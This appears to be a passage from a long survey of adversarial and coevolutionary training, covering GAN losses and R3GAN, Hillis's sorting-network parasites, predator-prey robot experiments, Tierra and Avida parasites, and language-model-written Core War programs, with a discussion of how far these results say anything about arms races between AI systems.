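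Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* that a better loss makes most of the tricks used to stabilize GAN training unnecessary. They combined the R1 and R2 gradient penalties with an older idea, the relativistic loss, in which the discriminator compares a generated image with a real one instead of judging each separately. Under the usual loss, a single boundary may separate all the real images from all the generated ones, and the generator can succeed by moving all its images just across it. Under the relativistic loss, there is in effect a boundary near every real image, so the generator no longer benefits from ignoring part of the data.

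On a dataset with 1,000 equally common modes, each a combination of three handwritten digits, training with the R1 penalty alone diverged under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help the relativistic version. Theory guarantees that R1 is enough near the equilibrium, but this was of little use because the networks start far from it. With both penalties, training was stable under the ordinary loss but the generator found only 693 modes, while under the relativistic loss it found all 1,000. The second penalty therefore fixed the instability, but finding every mode also required the relativistic loss.

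Huang and colleagues then built a simple image generator around this loss and called it R3GAN. They scored it by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of the features that an image classifier extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID is better. R3GAN generates an image in one pass through the network, while diffusion models, the main rivals of GANs, turn noise into an image gradually, often in dozens or hundreds of passes.

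| Dataset and image width in pixels | R3GAN | Best earlier GAN compared | Best diffusion model compared (passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces, 256 | 2.75 | 3.78 | 4.98 (200) |
| FFHQ faces, 64 | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.39 (79) |
| CIFAR-10 objects, 32 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 2.48 (35) |
| ImageNet, 32 | 1.27 | 12.3 | 2.87 (1,000) |
| ImageNet, 64 | 2.09 | 4.06 | 2.23 (79) |

The table leaves out GANs whose discriminator contains a classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of them, StyleGAN-XL, has lower FIDs than R3GAN on four of the five datasets, including 1.52 on the last one in the table. But FID also relies on an ImageNet classifier, and earlier research found that this kind of discriminator improves FID without making the images look better to people. A fixed metric is useful only as long as adversarial training does not optimize the generator for the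 features that metric measures.

The new loss accounts for only part of these results. In shorter training runs on the faces, a version of StyleGAN2 with its tricks removed scored 12.46. The new loss lowered the score to 11.65, and a more modern network architecture lowered it further to 7.05. The loss helped mostly by keeping training stable when the researchers changed the architecture. The model's outputs were also slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models on the larger ImageNet images, and Huang and colleagues had not yet tried higher-resolution ImageNet images or large text-to-image models.

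### Adversarial losses in 2025 and 2026

Later work showed that gradient penalties do not stabilise every GAN. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the relativistic loss with approximate versions of both penalties on a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Training diverged at every penalty strength they tried. They attribute this to the game having too many solutions. The generator is rewarded for producing the right collection of images, regardless of which random input becomes which image, so the assignment keeps drifting during training.

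One partial remedy for this instability is an extra loss that doesn't depend on the discriminator. It keeps each output as close as possible to its input, which favours one particular assignment of inputs to outputs. After 20 epochs, the best FID was about 172 without this loss and 54 with it. The loss also pulls the generator away from realistic images, so its weight has to be reduced during training. The largest standard-depth model reached an FID of 2.38 on 256-pixel ImageNet images when generating in one pass, and a much deeper one reached 1.94.

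By this time most developers used adversarial losses as one component among several. Methods that compress a diffusion model into one or a few passes tend to produce slightly blurred images. Discriminators detect blur well, so many of these methods add an adversarial loss as a finishing step. *GAS* (2025) uses R3GAN's loss to improve fast sampling from diffusion models, and *AgentGarten* (2026) uses the same kind of loss to train a renderer for simulated worlds. However, *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting R3GAN to fill gaps in time series.

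In October 2026, Li, You and Huang showed in *ROAD* that an adversarial loss alone can compress two large many-pass text-to-image diffusion models into one-pass versions. On a standard set of 10,000 captions, the one-pass versions had FIDs of 11.03 and 13.73, compared with 19.29 and 18.01 for the original models (lower is better), though some competing methods still scored better on measures of human preference.

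Their work also details a case of two networks adapting too closely to each other. The discriminator receives randomly mixed features from a fixed vision network instead of the images themselves. Earlier designs chose this mixing once and kept it. With a fixed mixing, image quality improved quickly, then fluctuated and slowly got worse, while the discriminator still confidently separated real images from generated ones, scoring the real ones about 5.0 higher on average. When Li and colleagues replaced the mixing with a new random one, the gap fell to about 0.

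That drop alone is weak evidence about the generator, since a discriminator trained on one mixing might fail on another whatever the quality of the images. In a second, more informative test, new simple classifiers were trained to tell real from generated images, and they found this harder through the old mixing than through a new one. The generator had removed the flaws that were easy to detect through the old mixing, and those that remained were easier to detect through a different one. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps stopped the decline and lowered the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. Standard methods against overfitting, tested with the fixed mixing, lowered it only to 14.38. Regularly changing the discriminator's mixing had much of the effect that a varied population of opponents has in game theory.

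### How far the analogy reaches

GANs are good evidence that a contest between two capable learners can fail to settle even when an ideal end point exists, and that changing the rules can fix this. In the Dirac-GAN, adding one term to one player's payoff makes the players' distance from that point shrink steadily instead of growing. Larger GANs became much easier to train after similar changes.

The remedies for GAN instability, however, depend on one developer controlling both networks. That developer writes both losses and can add a gradient penalty, which restrains the discriminator to make training more stable. No one has that control over two rival companies' systems, and neither company has a reason to restrain its own system while the other does not. GANs also have a fixed target, because the real images do not change in response to the generator, while two competing trading programs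 or armed drones have no equivalent.

GANs are weak evidence about escalation. In the unpenalised Dirac-GAN, the two parameters together end up 145 times as far from equilibrium after 1,000 steps as they started. This growth comes from the size of the steps and disappears as the steps shrink toward zero. It resembles an arms race in that neither side gains anything, but it does not reflect growing offensive ability. A generator can only output an image and a discriminator can only output a score, so neither can win by sabotage or by deceiving a third party, and the experiments cannot show whether competition would select for such methods.

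A trained generator can still do harm, and Huang and colleagues mention deepfakes and disinformation as examples. Diffusion models trained without an adversary can make the same kinds of fake images, so this danger comes from the quality of the images, not from adversarial competition.

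## Coevolution experiments with algorithms and robots

Researchers used learning opponents to improve solutions long before GANs. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) bred sorting programs alongside a population of test cases. He called the test cases parasites because they scored points when the programs failed. The goal was fixed, as in a GAN, because a correct program must sort every list. The parasites only determined which lists each program was tested on.

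### Sorting networks and their parasites

The programs were sorting networks. A sorting network compares pairs of positions in a list, in a fixed sequence, and swaps the two numbers if they are out of order. For three numbers, comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again always sorts them. The hard part is using as few of these comparisons, called exchanges, as possible. For 16 numbers, Bose and Nelson published a network with 65 exchanges in 1962 and conjectured that this was the minimum. Others reached 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Later in 1969, Green found a network with 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

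A sorting network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list. A 16-input network can therefore be fully checked with 2^16 = 65,536 tests, rather than by trying all of the roughly 21 trillion orders of 16 different numbers.

Hillis's population contained 65,536 networks on a two-dimensional grid. Each network had two copies of its genetic instructions. Where the copies agreed, the network received one exchange, and where they differed, it received both exchanges, so its length could vary from 60 to 120. All the networks started with the same 32 exchanges, taken from the best known designs, and the rest were random. In every generation, the computer scored each network by the share of randomly sampled lists it sorted, removed the worse half of the population and let the survivors mate with near neighbours. After runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 exchanges,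 no better than Bose and Nelson's.

Hillis then placed a parasite at each position on the grid. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and the parasites evolved by the same kind of selection, mutation and mating as the networks. A parasite's score was the number of its lists that the network at the same position failed to sort. The best network from these runs had 61 exchanges, one more than Green's.

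He gave two reasons for the gain. The first is that parasites kept the networks from settling on a mediocre design. Without parasites, one good but imperfect design, or a few equally good ones, spread across the grid, and any further improvement required changes that first made the network worse. With parasites, when a design became common, the lists it could not sort multiplied, and it lost its advantage over rarer designs. Populations with fixed tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while those with parasites showed no such tendency even after tens of thousands.

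The second reason is that the parasites made testing more efficient. After the first few generations, almost every network could sort almost every random list, so most tests could not show which networks were better. The parasites concentrated on lists that still caused failures, so each network needed only a few tests and each generation took less time to compute.

This evidence is thin by current standards. Hillis wrote that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he reported only the best network of each kind, without the number of runs, an average or any statistical test. He also tried varying the tests over time or across the grid without letting them evolve, but he described only the evolving version in detail. His results therefore cannot show how much of the gain required an adversary and how much came from varied tests.

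### How much the adversary contributes

In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell made a better-controlled comparison on a different task. A row of 149 cells, each containing 0 or 1, must determine which value is in the majority. At each step, every cell updates its value using the same rule, which depends only on the cell's own value and those of its three neighbours on each side. The rule succeeds if every cell has the initial majority value within 320 steps.

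Pagie and Mitchell evolved 900 rules on a grid and scored each on nine nearby starting rows. In one version, a fixed procedure generated new random rows every generation. In the other, the rows evolved too and scored points when a rule misclassified them. A rule of the most sophisticated kind emerged in 86 of 100 runs with evolving rows, compared with 2 of 100 runs with random rows.

This was largely because the evolving rows exploited a shortcut that mediocre rules relied on. For example, a rule might settle on 0 unless the row contained a long unbroken block of 1s, which then spread to every cell. In random rows, such a block is a reasonable sign that most cells are 1s. But the evolving rows came to include misleading blocks, such as a long block of 1s in a row of mostly 0s. The shortcut stopped working, and rules that combined information from different parts of the row took over.

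In a third version, only the proportion of 1s in each row could evolve, and the computer filled in the cells at random. Misleading blocks could no longer evolve, and the number of successful runs fell sharply, to 23. But the best rules from successful runs classified an average of 80% of randomly generated rows correctly, compared with 76% when the rows could evolve freely. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the freely evolving rows had made the rules adapt to unusual inputs.

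All three versions used a grid, so the comparison does not measure the grid's effect. For evidence of that effect, Pagie and Mitchell cite earlier work by Pagie and Hogeweg, whose model found good solutions when individuals interacted only with their neighbours but oscillated when the researchers continually mixed the population. On a grid, different types can survive in different places, so no single type takes over everywhere. Hillis's parasites also lived on a grid, and his success may have depended on it.

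### How coevolution fails

The oscillation in the majority task is a simple case of cycling. While most rows contain more 1s than 0s, a rule that always answers 1 does well. Rows with more 0s then spread because that rule gets them wrong. Rules that always answer 0 replace it, and rows with more 1s spread again. The rules keep changing but never evolve the ability to compare the numbers of 0s and 1s.

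*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes other ways coevolution can go wrong, including over-specialisation. If tennis players evolve against opponents with slow reactions, they may hit the ball harder and harder but lose agility and stamina, which leaves them helpless against an all-round player. A common remedy is to divide the reward for beating an opponent among all the players who beat it. Players then earn more for beating an opponent nobody else can beat than for repeating a common victory, which helps keep different skills in the population.

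Another failure is stable mediocrity, in which two populations stay evenly matched without becoming good. Suppose two populations of chess players take turns playing white, and every player loses whenever it has black. Each player wins half its games, just as it would if all the players were equally matched masters. Cartlidge's second example has one population generating coin tosses and another predicting them. If half the predictors always say heads and the other half always say tails, they are right half the time on average, as they would be if each guessed at random. But any one of them would lose every time to an opponent that always produced the other side.

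To study such failures without the complications of a real task, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack introduced number games in 2001. A player in these games is one or more numbers, so the experimenter can see how good it really is. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analyse a game in which each player is a pair of numbers and higher numbers are better. The rule compares two players only on the coordinate where they are closer together, and the higher value wins. For example, (−1, 2) beats (2, 1), because their second numbers are closer and 2 is more than 1. Similarly, (0, 0) beats (−1, 2), and (2, 1) beats (0, 0). A learner could move from (2, 1) to (−1, 2) to (0, 0), beating its previous version each time, while the sum of its numbers fell from 3 to 1 to 0.

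A learner need not get caught in such a cycle of strategies. Funes and Pujals studied a learner that makes a small random change and keeps it if the new version beats the old. They proved that it makes steady progress in this game, because the winning changes raise both numbers on average. In a game where the winning changes cancel out exactly, the learner wanders at random. In a third kind of game, they lead in the wrong direction, and the learner becomes ever more likely to lose to its own ancestors. Generating many changes and keeping the one that does best against the others can prevent this decline but not the random wandering.

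### Parasites that do better by losing sometimes

In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock showed that disengagement can happen even in a game with no cycles. Their game was inspired by Watson and Pollack's. Each host is a string of 100 binary digits, and its score is the number of 1s it contains. Each parasite has two such strings, and its score is the number of positions where at least one string has a 1. The higher score wins. Random mutation alone would give hosts an average score of 50 and parasites an average of 75, so the parasites have a built-in advantage.

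When parasites earned more for every win, both populations improved at first. In a typical run, every parasite was beating every host by about generation 75. Selection then had no effect, so both populations drifted back towards 50 and 75 and stayed disengaged until about generation 450. When the parasites had three strings instead of two, the populations disengaged almost immediately and did not recover.

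Cartlidge and Bullock based their remedy on the fact that a parasite gains little by incapacitating its host if, like the common cold, it spreads only while the host is up and about. They gave parasites the highest reward when hosts won a quarter of their contests, and less if hosts won more or fewer. Every run then stayed engaged, even with three-string parasites. Both hosts and parasites became stronger than when parasites were rewarded for winning every time. The hosts still fell short of a perfect 100, and Cartlidge and Bullock suspect this was because the parasites were not rewarded for winning more often.

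They also tried the method on sorting networks with 13 inputs, running each setting 30 times and testing the best networks on every possible input. Restrained parasites produced clearly better networks with 25 individuals in each population, but the advantage shrank with 50 and 100. This fits the explanation that restraint helps by preventing disengagement, because larger populations are less likely to reach a point where every member of one beats every member of the other. Cartlidge and Bullock call the result suggestive, however, since they did not measure disengagement directly in this task. Hillis's populations were more than 600 times as large as the largest of these, so they probably had little need for restrained parasites.

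This remedy restrains the side that would otherwise win too easily, as the gradient penalty does in GANs, so it also needs someone who controls both sides.

### Measuring progress when the opponents change

Hillis could check a network against every possible input, and the number games show each player's quality directly. Most tasks have no such measure of quality, and scores against current opponents cannot substitute for one because the opponents change too.

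In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to tell whether coevolving populations are improving or cycling. After a run ends, the best individual of each generation plays against the best opponent of every earlier generation, and the experimenter shades a cell in a grid to show each result. If later individuals beat older opponents by growing margins, the shading changes smoothly across the grid. If the populations cycle regularly, the shading forms diagonal stripes.

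In practice, CIAO plots are often harder to read. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, examined 22 from the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten looked like tartan, an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. None had the expected stripes. Some researchers had interpreted tartan patterns as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock simulated rock-paper-scissors players and showed that irregular cycling does produce this pattern, but random drift can too.

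Cliff and Miller's test can show only historical progress. The master tournament extends it by having the best individual of each generation play the best opponents of all generations, including later ones. A rise in these scores is some evidence of global progress. But the later opponents may resemble ones the learner has already met, because they descend from them. Opponents from a separate run provide a more independent test.

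### Predator and prey robots

Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who devised the master tournament, wanted to know whether competing robots would enter the kind of arms race that Dawkins and Krebs had described. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), they simulated two small wheeled robots in a square arena 47 cm wide. The predator had a camera, while the prey could move twice as fast but sensed objects only within 3 to 4 cm. A simple neural network controlled each robot's wheels. The predator won if it touched the prey within 500 time steps (at most 50 seconds), and otherwise the prey won.

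Two populations of 100 robots evolved for 100 generations, and each robot faced the best opponents of the previous ten generations. Over ten runs, average master tournament scores did not rise at all. Good strategies appeared and then disappeared again because the populations were cycling:

- Predators that chased the prey caught those that stayed still near a wall.
- Prey that kept moving fast escaped from the chasers.
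- Predators that waited for the prey to come close caught the fast movers.
- Prey that stayed still were safe from predators that waited.

In the best run, the prey evolved fast movement in generation 21, lost it 15 generations later and evolved it again in generations 58 and 98. The same experiment with real robots produced similar performance and dynamics, although real-world noise eliminated some fragile strategies.

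Nolfi and Floreano then tried an archive, an idea that Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew had called a hall of fame. Each robot faced ten opponents drawn at random from all previous generations. Master tournament scores rose steadily to near the maximum. The archive robots were also harder to beat than the original ones when the two groups met, but by less than one would expect from the tournament scores.

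The archive's advantage disappeared when the prey had a camera too. With better senses, the prey could refine a strategy instead of switching, and ordinary coevolution produced progress without an archive. Adding the archive raised the tournament scores further, but when robots from the two methods met, those evolved without it tended to do better. Simione and Nolfi later concluded from this that an archive guarantees historical progress but not global progress, because robots can become too closely adapted to the opponents stored in it. Cartlidge points out that as the archive grows, current opponents make up a smaller share of the tests, until the contest is close to ordinary evolution against a fixed test and can get stuck in the same way.

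In another experiment, Nolfi and Floreano froze the best robots from each set of runs and evolved a new population of opponents from scratch against each one. In all the set-ups described above, the new opponents performed perfectly or nearly perfectly, even against robots whose tournament scores had risen steadily. Evolution had produced robots that could handle a wider range of opponents, but a specialist could still defeat any one of them.

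Nolfi and Floreano found one partial exception when they replaced the cameras with light sensors, put a lamp on each robot and added obstacles to a larger arena. In eight of ten cases, new predators then caught the coevolved prey less than 15% of the time. The predators that had evolved alongside the prey caught it at least 25% of the time in nine of ten runs, so it could be caught. The new predators failed because almost none of them caught the prey in the first generation, which meant selection could not favor the better ones. A new attacker's failure is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the attacker never received a useful learning signal. New prey, by contrast, learned to escape even the best predators.

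Nolfi and Floreano questioned the usual view of cycling as a failure. They concluded that if no single strategy works against all the opponent's strategies, a population may do best by keeping strategies that it can easily change into one another. They expected this to favour robots that could adapt to an opponent within their own lifetime, which the robots in these experiments could not do.

### Filtering out narrow improvements

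Twenty-one years later, Simione and Nolfi achieved the lasting progress that the earlier robots had lacked. They simulated robots in a larger arena and kept populations of 80 predators and 80 prey. In each phase, ten robots from one population evolved for 100 generations against ten strong and dissimilar opponents. The algorithm then tested these ten new robots and the 80 existing ones against all 80 opponents and kept the best 80. This step was likely to remove any robot that had improved against its ten training opponents but become worse against the other 70. Machine-learning researchers take the same precaution when they test a model on data not used in training.

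Five runs lasted 150,000 generations each. A predator scored close to 1 if it caught the prey at once and 0 if it never did. The final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Judged by performance against opponents from the end of the run, predators improved until about generation 80,000 and prey until about generation 120,000.

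Both sides improved while their scores against each other stayed fairly stable, as in Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis. The contest therefore produced both escalation in skill and greater robustness. Winning robots had learned to vary their movements to confuse an opponent and to switch between driving forwards and backwards. But, like the networks in a GAN, they had no opportunity to learn harmful methods.

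The control runs help show which parts of the method mattered. Robots that evolved against all 80 current opponents at once, without the filter, made neither historical nor global progress, so facing many current opponents was not enough. A simplified version kept the filter but dropped the selection of dissimilar opponents and the extra credit for beating strong ones. It still produced long-term progress, though its final robots were weaker.

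Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared a version of this method, which they call Generalist, with three kinds of archive. The first stored the best robot of every generation. The second limited the archive's size by removing robots that others consistently outperformed. The third combined robots from ten separately evolving populations in one archive, to make the opponents more varied. Each method had ten runs and the same total amount of simulated experience. The best predator and the best prey from every run then met all the champions of the other side, most of which came from other runs:

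| Method | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Archive of limited size | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive shared by ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The prey's score is 1 minus the predator's, so higher is better in both columns. Generalist champions did significantly better than all the others, and the shared archive did significantly better than the simple one. The limited archive's advantage over the simple one could have been due to chance.

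All four methods produced global progress in the long term, but only Generalist did so in every phase of evolution. Archives did better here than Simione and Nolfi's reading of the 1998 experiment would suggest. A newer learning algorithm may be part of the reason. It estimates a direction of improvement from 40 random variants and partly continues in its previous directions. Nolfi and Pagliuca expected this to help robots stay effective against earlier opponents, but they did not include runs of the algorithm without an archive or filter, so its contribution is unknown.

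Even the best method left weaknesses. One Generalist predator was effective against most prey but spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth. Nolfi and Pagliuca found this by testing the predator against existing champions. Unlike Nolfi and Floreano in 1998, they did not evolve new opponents against the finished robots, so it is still unclear how easily a specialized opponent could defeat the other robots.

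## Artificial life experiments with parasites and fighting programs

In the previous section, the experimenters decided what counted as success and which robots reproduced, so a robot could win only by catching an opponent or getting away from one. Researchers in artificial life, a field that recreates lifelike processes in software, often make neither decision. Programs that copy themselves faster or survive longer leave more descendants, whatever their method, so harmful strategies that nobody planned can appear more easily.

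### Unplanned parasites in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) described an early example called Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Its descendants soon filled most of the memory, and the system then deleted programs to make room, usually starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors. Copying errors and random bit flips introduced variation. As Thearling and Ray (1997) point out in *Evolving Parallel Computation*, Tierra never calculates a fitness score, so a program's success depends in effect on how quickly it reproduces.

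A program in Tierra can write only to its own block of memory and to a block reserved for its offspring. But it can read and run any other program's code, and parasites evolved that exploit this. Each program marks its parts with short patterns and finds them by searching nearby memory. If one particular bit flips, the marker for the copying routine becomes the marker for the end of the program. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lack the copying routine. To reproduce, such an offspring searches for the missing routine and, if a complete program is close enough, runs that program's routine to copy itself.

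Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. They did not damage their hosts directly, but they had much less code to copy, so they competed well for memory and processor time. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find a copying routine and died out, which allowed the hosts to recover. Over longer periods, new defences and ways around them evolved:

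- Some hosts with 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite. They dominated the memory for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing to spread.
- A parasite with 51 instructions got around this immunity. Ray tested 15 variants of that length against an immune host, and only one could persist.
- Hyper-parasites let a parasite run their copying routine but never gave control back. The parasite's processor then made copies of the hyper-parasite, and the parasites went extinct.
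- The programs left after this were close relatives. Some of them, with 61 instructions, came to depend on similar neighbours and could reproduce only in groups.
- Cheaters with only 27 instructions settled between these neighbours and took control of the processor as it passed from one to the next.

Ray told the University of Delaware magazine Messenger that he had "no idea" all these types would appear. In a longer paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he calls the sequence an arms race and says it took about a billion executed instructions.

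Tierra is good evidence that competition can produce exploitation, defence and cheating from a program that contains none of them, but much weaker evidence that it produces robustness. The immune hosts resisted parasites that had evolved alongside their ancestors, but a slightly different parasite could still live off them. The programs also became far more efficient. The ancestor needed 839 processor cycles per copy, while the smallest self-copying program, with 22 instructions, needed 146. But parasites may have had little to do with that gain, because every program was under pressure to copy itself quickly.

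In one experiment, Ray compared communities with and without a parasite. He switched off mutation and put hosts of 20 different lengths into the same memory. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest kinds remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite. Parasites can therefore preserve variety among their hosts, an effect that mattered in later experiments.

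### Parasites and complexity in Avida

Avida, a later system of self-copying programs, made it practical to repeat such experiments many times under controlled conditions. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used it in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* to test whether parasites cause their hosts to evolve more complex abilities.

Hosts in their experiment obtain resources they need by computing at least one of nine logic functions. The only logic operation built into their instruction set is NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. A function's complexity is the smallest number of NAND operations that can compute it. NOT needs one, while EQU, which checks whether two inputs are equal, needs five. Even the shortest program for EQU contains nearly 20 instructions that must work together precisely. More complex functions earn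 no extra resources.

A parasite can infect a host if they compute at least one function in common, so a host that computes only EQU is safe from a parasite that computes only NOT. Once a parasite infects a host, it takes 80% of the host's processor time.

Zaman and colleagues ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, each starting from a single host that could compute only NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others. Average complexity also rose much faster and further with parasites. It rose a little without them because hosts that could not compute even NOT could not reproduce, so random change from the starting point could only increase complexity.

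EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations in an earlier Avida study without parasites, which gave hosts larger rewards for more complex functions. Parasites were nearly as effective as this reward scheme, which people had designed to lead evolution step by step towards EQU.

### What the control runs rule out

Parasites could have had this effect simply by being varied, by changing over time or by forcing hosts to keep finding new defences. Zaman and colleagues tested these explanations by changing the parasites that the hosts faced and comparing the hosts' final complexity with that in the two main groups:

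| Parasites the hosts faced | Compared with no parasites | Compared with coevolving parasites |
|---|---|---|
| Coevolving, then removed halfway | Higher | Lower |
| Frozen in the mixture present halfway through an earlier run | Higher | Lower |
| Replayed as they had changed in an earlier run | Higher | Lower |
| One mutant at a time | No detectable difference | Lower |

Hosts whose parasites were removed halfway through the experiment kept some lasting complexity, but far less than hosts whose parasites stayed. The parasites therefore continued to promote complexity in the second half of the experiment.

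The frozen parasites were varied and capable because they came from a point when most of the complexity had already evolved, but they could not evolve in response to the hosts. Their weaker effect shows that a diverse set of strong opponents is not enough by itself.

The replayed parasites changed over time, but in response to hosts from an earlier run. Opponents that changed independently of the current hosts therefore had less effect than opponents that responded to them. This comparison is harder to interpret than the frozen one because hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 of the replay runs, compared with 12 of the coevolution runs and three of the 49 frozen runs. Many of the replay hosts spent part of the experiment without parasites, which could account for some of the difference.

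In the last control, the experimenters picked a single mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then a single mutant parasite that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. Each side kept adapting to the other, as in an arms race, but neither had a population. The hosts became no more complex than hosts that had never met a parasite, so the arms race cannot explain the original result.

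### The parasites' memory

The way hosts escape parasites is another reason to doubt that an arms race was enough. A host can escape by switching to any function that the parasites around it do not compute, whether simple or complex. Complex functions do not protect hosts against all simpler parasites, so neither side had to outdo the other in complexity. The first new function to evolve was usually NAND, which is no more complex than NOT, and hosts and parasites could have alternated between the two forever.

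Zaman and colleagues attribute the lack of such cycling to what they call the parasites' memory of earlier hosts. Suppose many hosts switch from NOT to NAND. Parasites that can compute NAND then spread, but they also benefit from keeping NOT, because some hosts still use it. Hosts therefore gain nothing by returning to NOT and have to find a function that few parasites can compute. The simple functions run out first, so hosts usually escape by switching to a more complex one. Individual parasites came to compute four or five functions on average, while most hosts computed only one.

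This also explains the single-mutant result. When there is only one host at a time, a parasite loses nothing by dropping a function that the host no longer uses, so an old defence can work again. In game theory, fictitious play avoids this problem by responding to all of an opponent's past moves. Avida's parasites had no record of the past, but the variety of surviving hosts favoured parasites that kept old abilities.

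Another experiment started with hosts and parasites that could already compute EQU. Complexity first fell quickly, because hosts escaped the parasites by switching to simpler functions. It then levelled off at roughly the same level as in the runs that started from NOT, well above that in runs without parasites. Parasites thus favoured hosts with functions that they could not yet exploit, and those functions were complex only when parasites could already exploit the simple ones.

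Zaman and colleagues note that this process and escalation can occur together. Parasites gained the ability to infect more kinds of host, and hosts took on functions that brought in no more resources than NOT. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, an overview of such experiments, explains that more complex tasks require longer programs, which reproduce more slowly. Both sides' abilities and the burden on hosts therefore grew as each side responded to the other, even though they were not simply competing on one scale.

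The hosts became better able to change, but they did not become robust in the sense of resisting every parasite, since a host that computes EQU is still vulnerable to every parasite that computes it too. The researchers tried every possible single-instruction mutation in the most common host from each population. Mutations that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The difference remained significant when the researchers compared only pairs of hosts that computed exactly the same functions. Nolfi and Floreano had similarly suggested that a population of their robots may do best with strategies it can easily change into others.

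Rising complexity can also break down. *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (2019) describes a separate model in which hosts reproduce by predicting their environment, and more complex behaviour can help them escape parasites. Complexity often surged but sometimes collapsed, apparently because it could keep growing only if hosts and parasites progressed at a similar pace. In Avida, too, 12 of the 50 parasite populations went extinct, 11 of them after the hosts had evolved one of the most complex functions.

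### Predators, prey and strategy chases

Hosts in Avida escape by changing what they compute, but animals can also escape through their behavior. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* describes a version of Avida in which programs move around a grid, look for food and can evolve to use simple vision. Mutations could also add an instruction for attacking other programs, and any program that made a kill became a predator. The researchers ran 30 populations with predators and 30 without for about 19,500 prey generations.

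Prey that evolved with predators used information from their sensors in an average of 9.4% of the instructions they executed, compared with 5.0% for prey that evolved alone. Making the environment more complicated by adding obstacles to the grid had no detectable effect on this share.

To measure progress, the researchers took predators from the middle of each run and released them among prey from different times in the same run. These predators caught later prey less often than earlier prey. Later predators were better at catching prey from the middle of the run. This part of the result fits an arms race, since both sides improved against past opponents and the predators' use of sensory information rose steadily throughout.

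Other measurements do not fit an arms race. During the second quarter of the runs, the prey's use of sensory information hardly changed, yet predators caught them less and less often. The prey were changing how they moved and turned without making their behaviour more complex, which the researchers call a strategy chase. Populations with predators tried a much wider range of movement patterns, and 27 of the 30 settled on a high-movement style that no population without predators reached. But the prey did not simply move more and more. When the researchers removed the predators, prey reduced their movement by about 15% early in evolution and 21% at the end, and the difference between these reductions is small enough to be due to chance. Final movement rates were also below the highest that the populations had tried.

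Evolving with predators also helped prey compete in an environment without them. The researchers put each population of prey that had evolved with predators into competition with each population that had evolved without them, in an environment that contained only food. A typical population from the first group ended up in the majority in 23.5 of its 30 competitions, compared with 7 for the second group, even though the second group had evolved in these same conditions. The first group's advantage was even greater when food grew back at a quarter of the usual rate.

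Abilities for spotting and avoiding predators probably also helped the prey find food. When the researchers made food invisible, the fitness of prey that had evolved with predators fell by about 10%, while the fitness of prey that had evolved without them hardly changed. Evolving with predators therefore made the prey robust to a new situation, even though the contest was over something else.

The experiment tested predators and prey only against opponents from their own run, so it cannot show how well they would cope with unfamiliar opponents. The researchers also blocked kills whenever a population had fewer than 700 prey. This kept the number of prey comparable between runs, but it prevented one side from driving the other to extinction, which Dawkins and Krebs had listed as one way an arms race can end.

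### Fighting programs written by a language model

Ray had doubted that warriors, the programs that try to crash each other in the game Core War, could evolve. Most instructions in the game's language, Redcode, include numbers and different ways of addressing memory. Counting all the combinations, Ray arrived at about 10^11 possible instructions, compared with 32 in Tierra. A random change to such a program is likely to break it. Researchers later did evolve warriors through random changes, but mostly in versions of the game with a small memory.

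Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), the MIT and Sakana AI researchers whose contest Clark described, used a language model to make the changes instead. Their method, set out in *Digital Red Queen*, gives GPT-4.1 mini a short Redcode manual. The model was trained on enough code to propose changes that often work, and a simulator then determines which warriors are good.

Each round of the method searches for a warrior that does well against previous winners in a shared memory. The search sorts candidates by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best candidate of each type. A weak but unusual program can therefore survive long enough to lead to something better. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the single best candidate, the search produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

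In the first experiment, the researchers took each of 294 human-written warriors as a fixed opponent and ran a 1,000-step search for a program that could beat it. Of the 294 warriors, 283 lost to or tied with at least one of the resulting specialists, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of them. Each specialist had adapted closely to its own opponent, like the robots trained against a narrow set of rivals.

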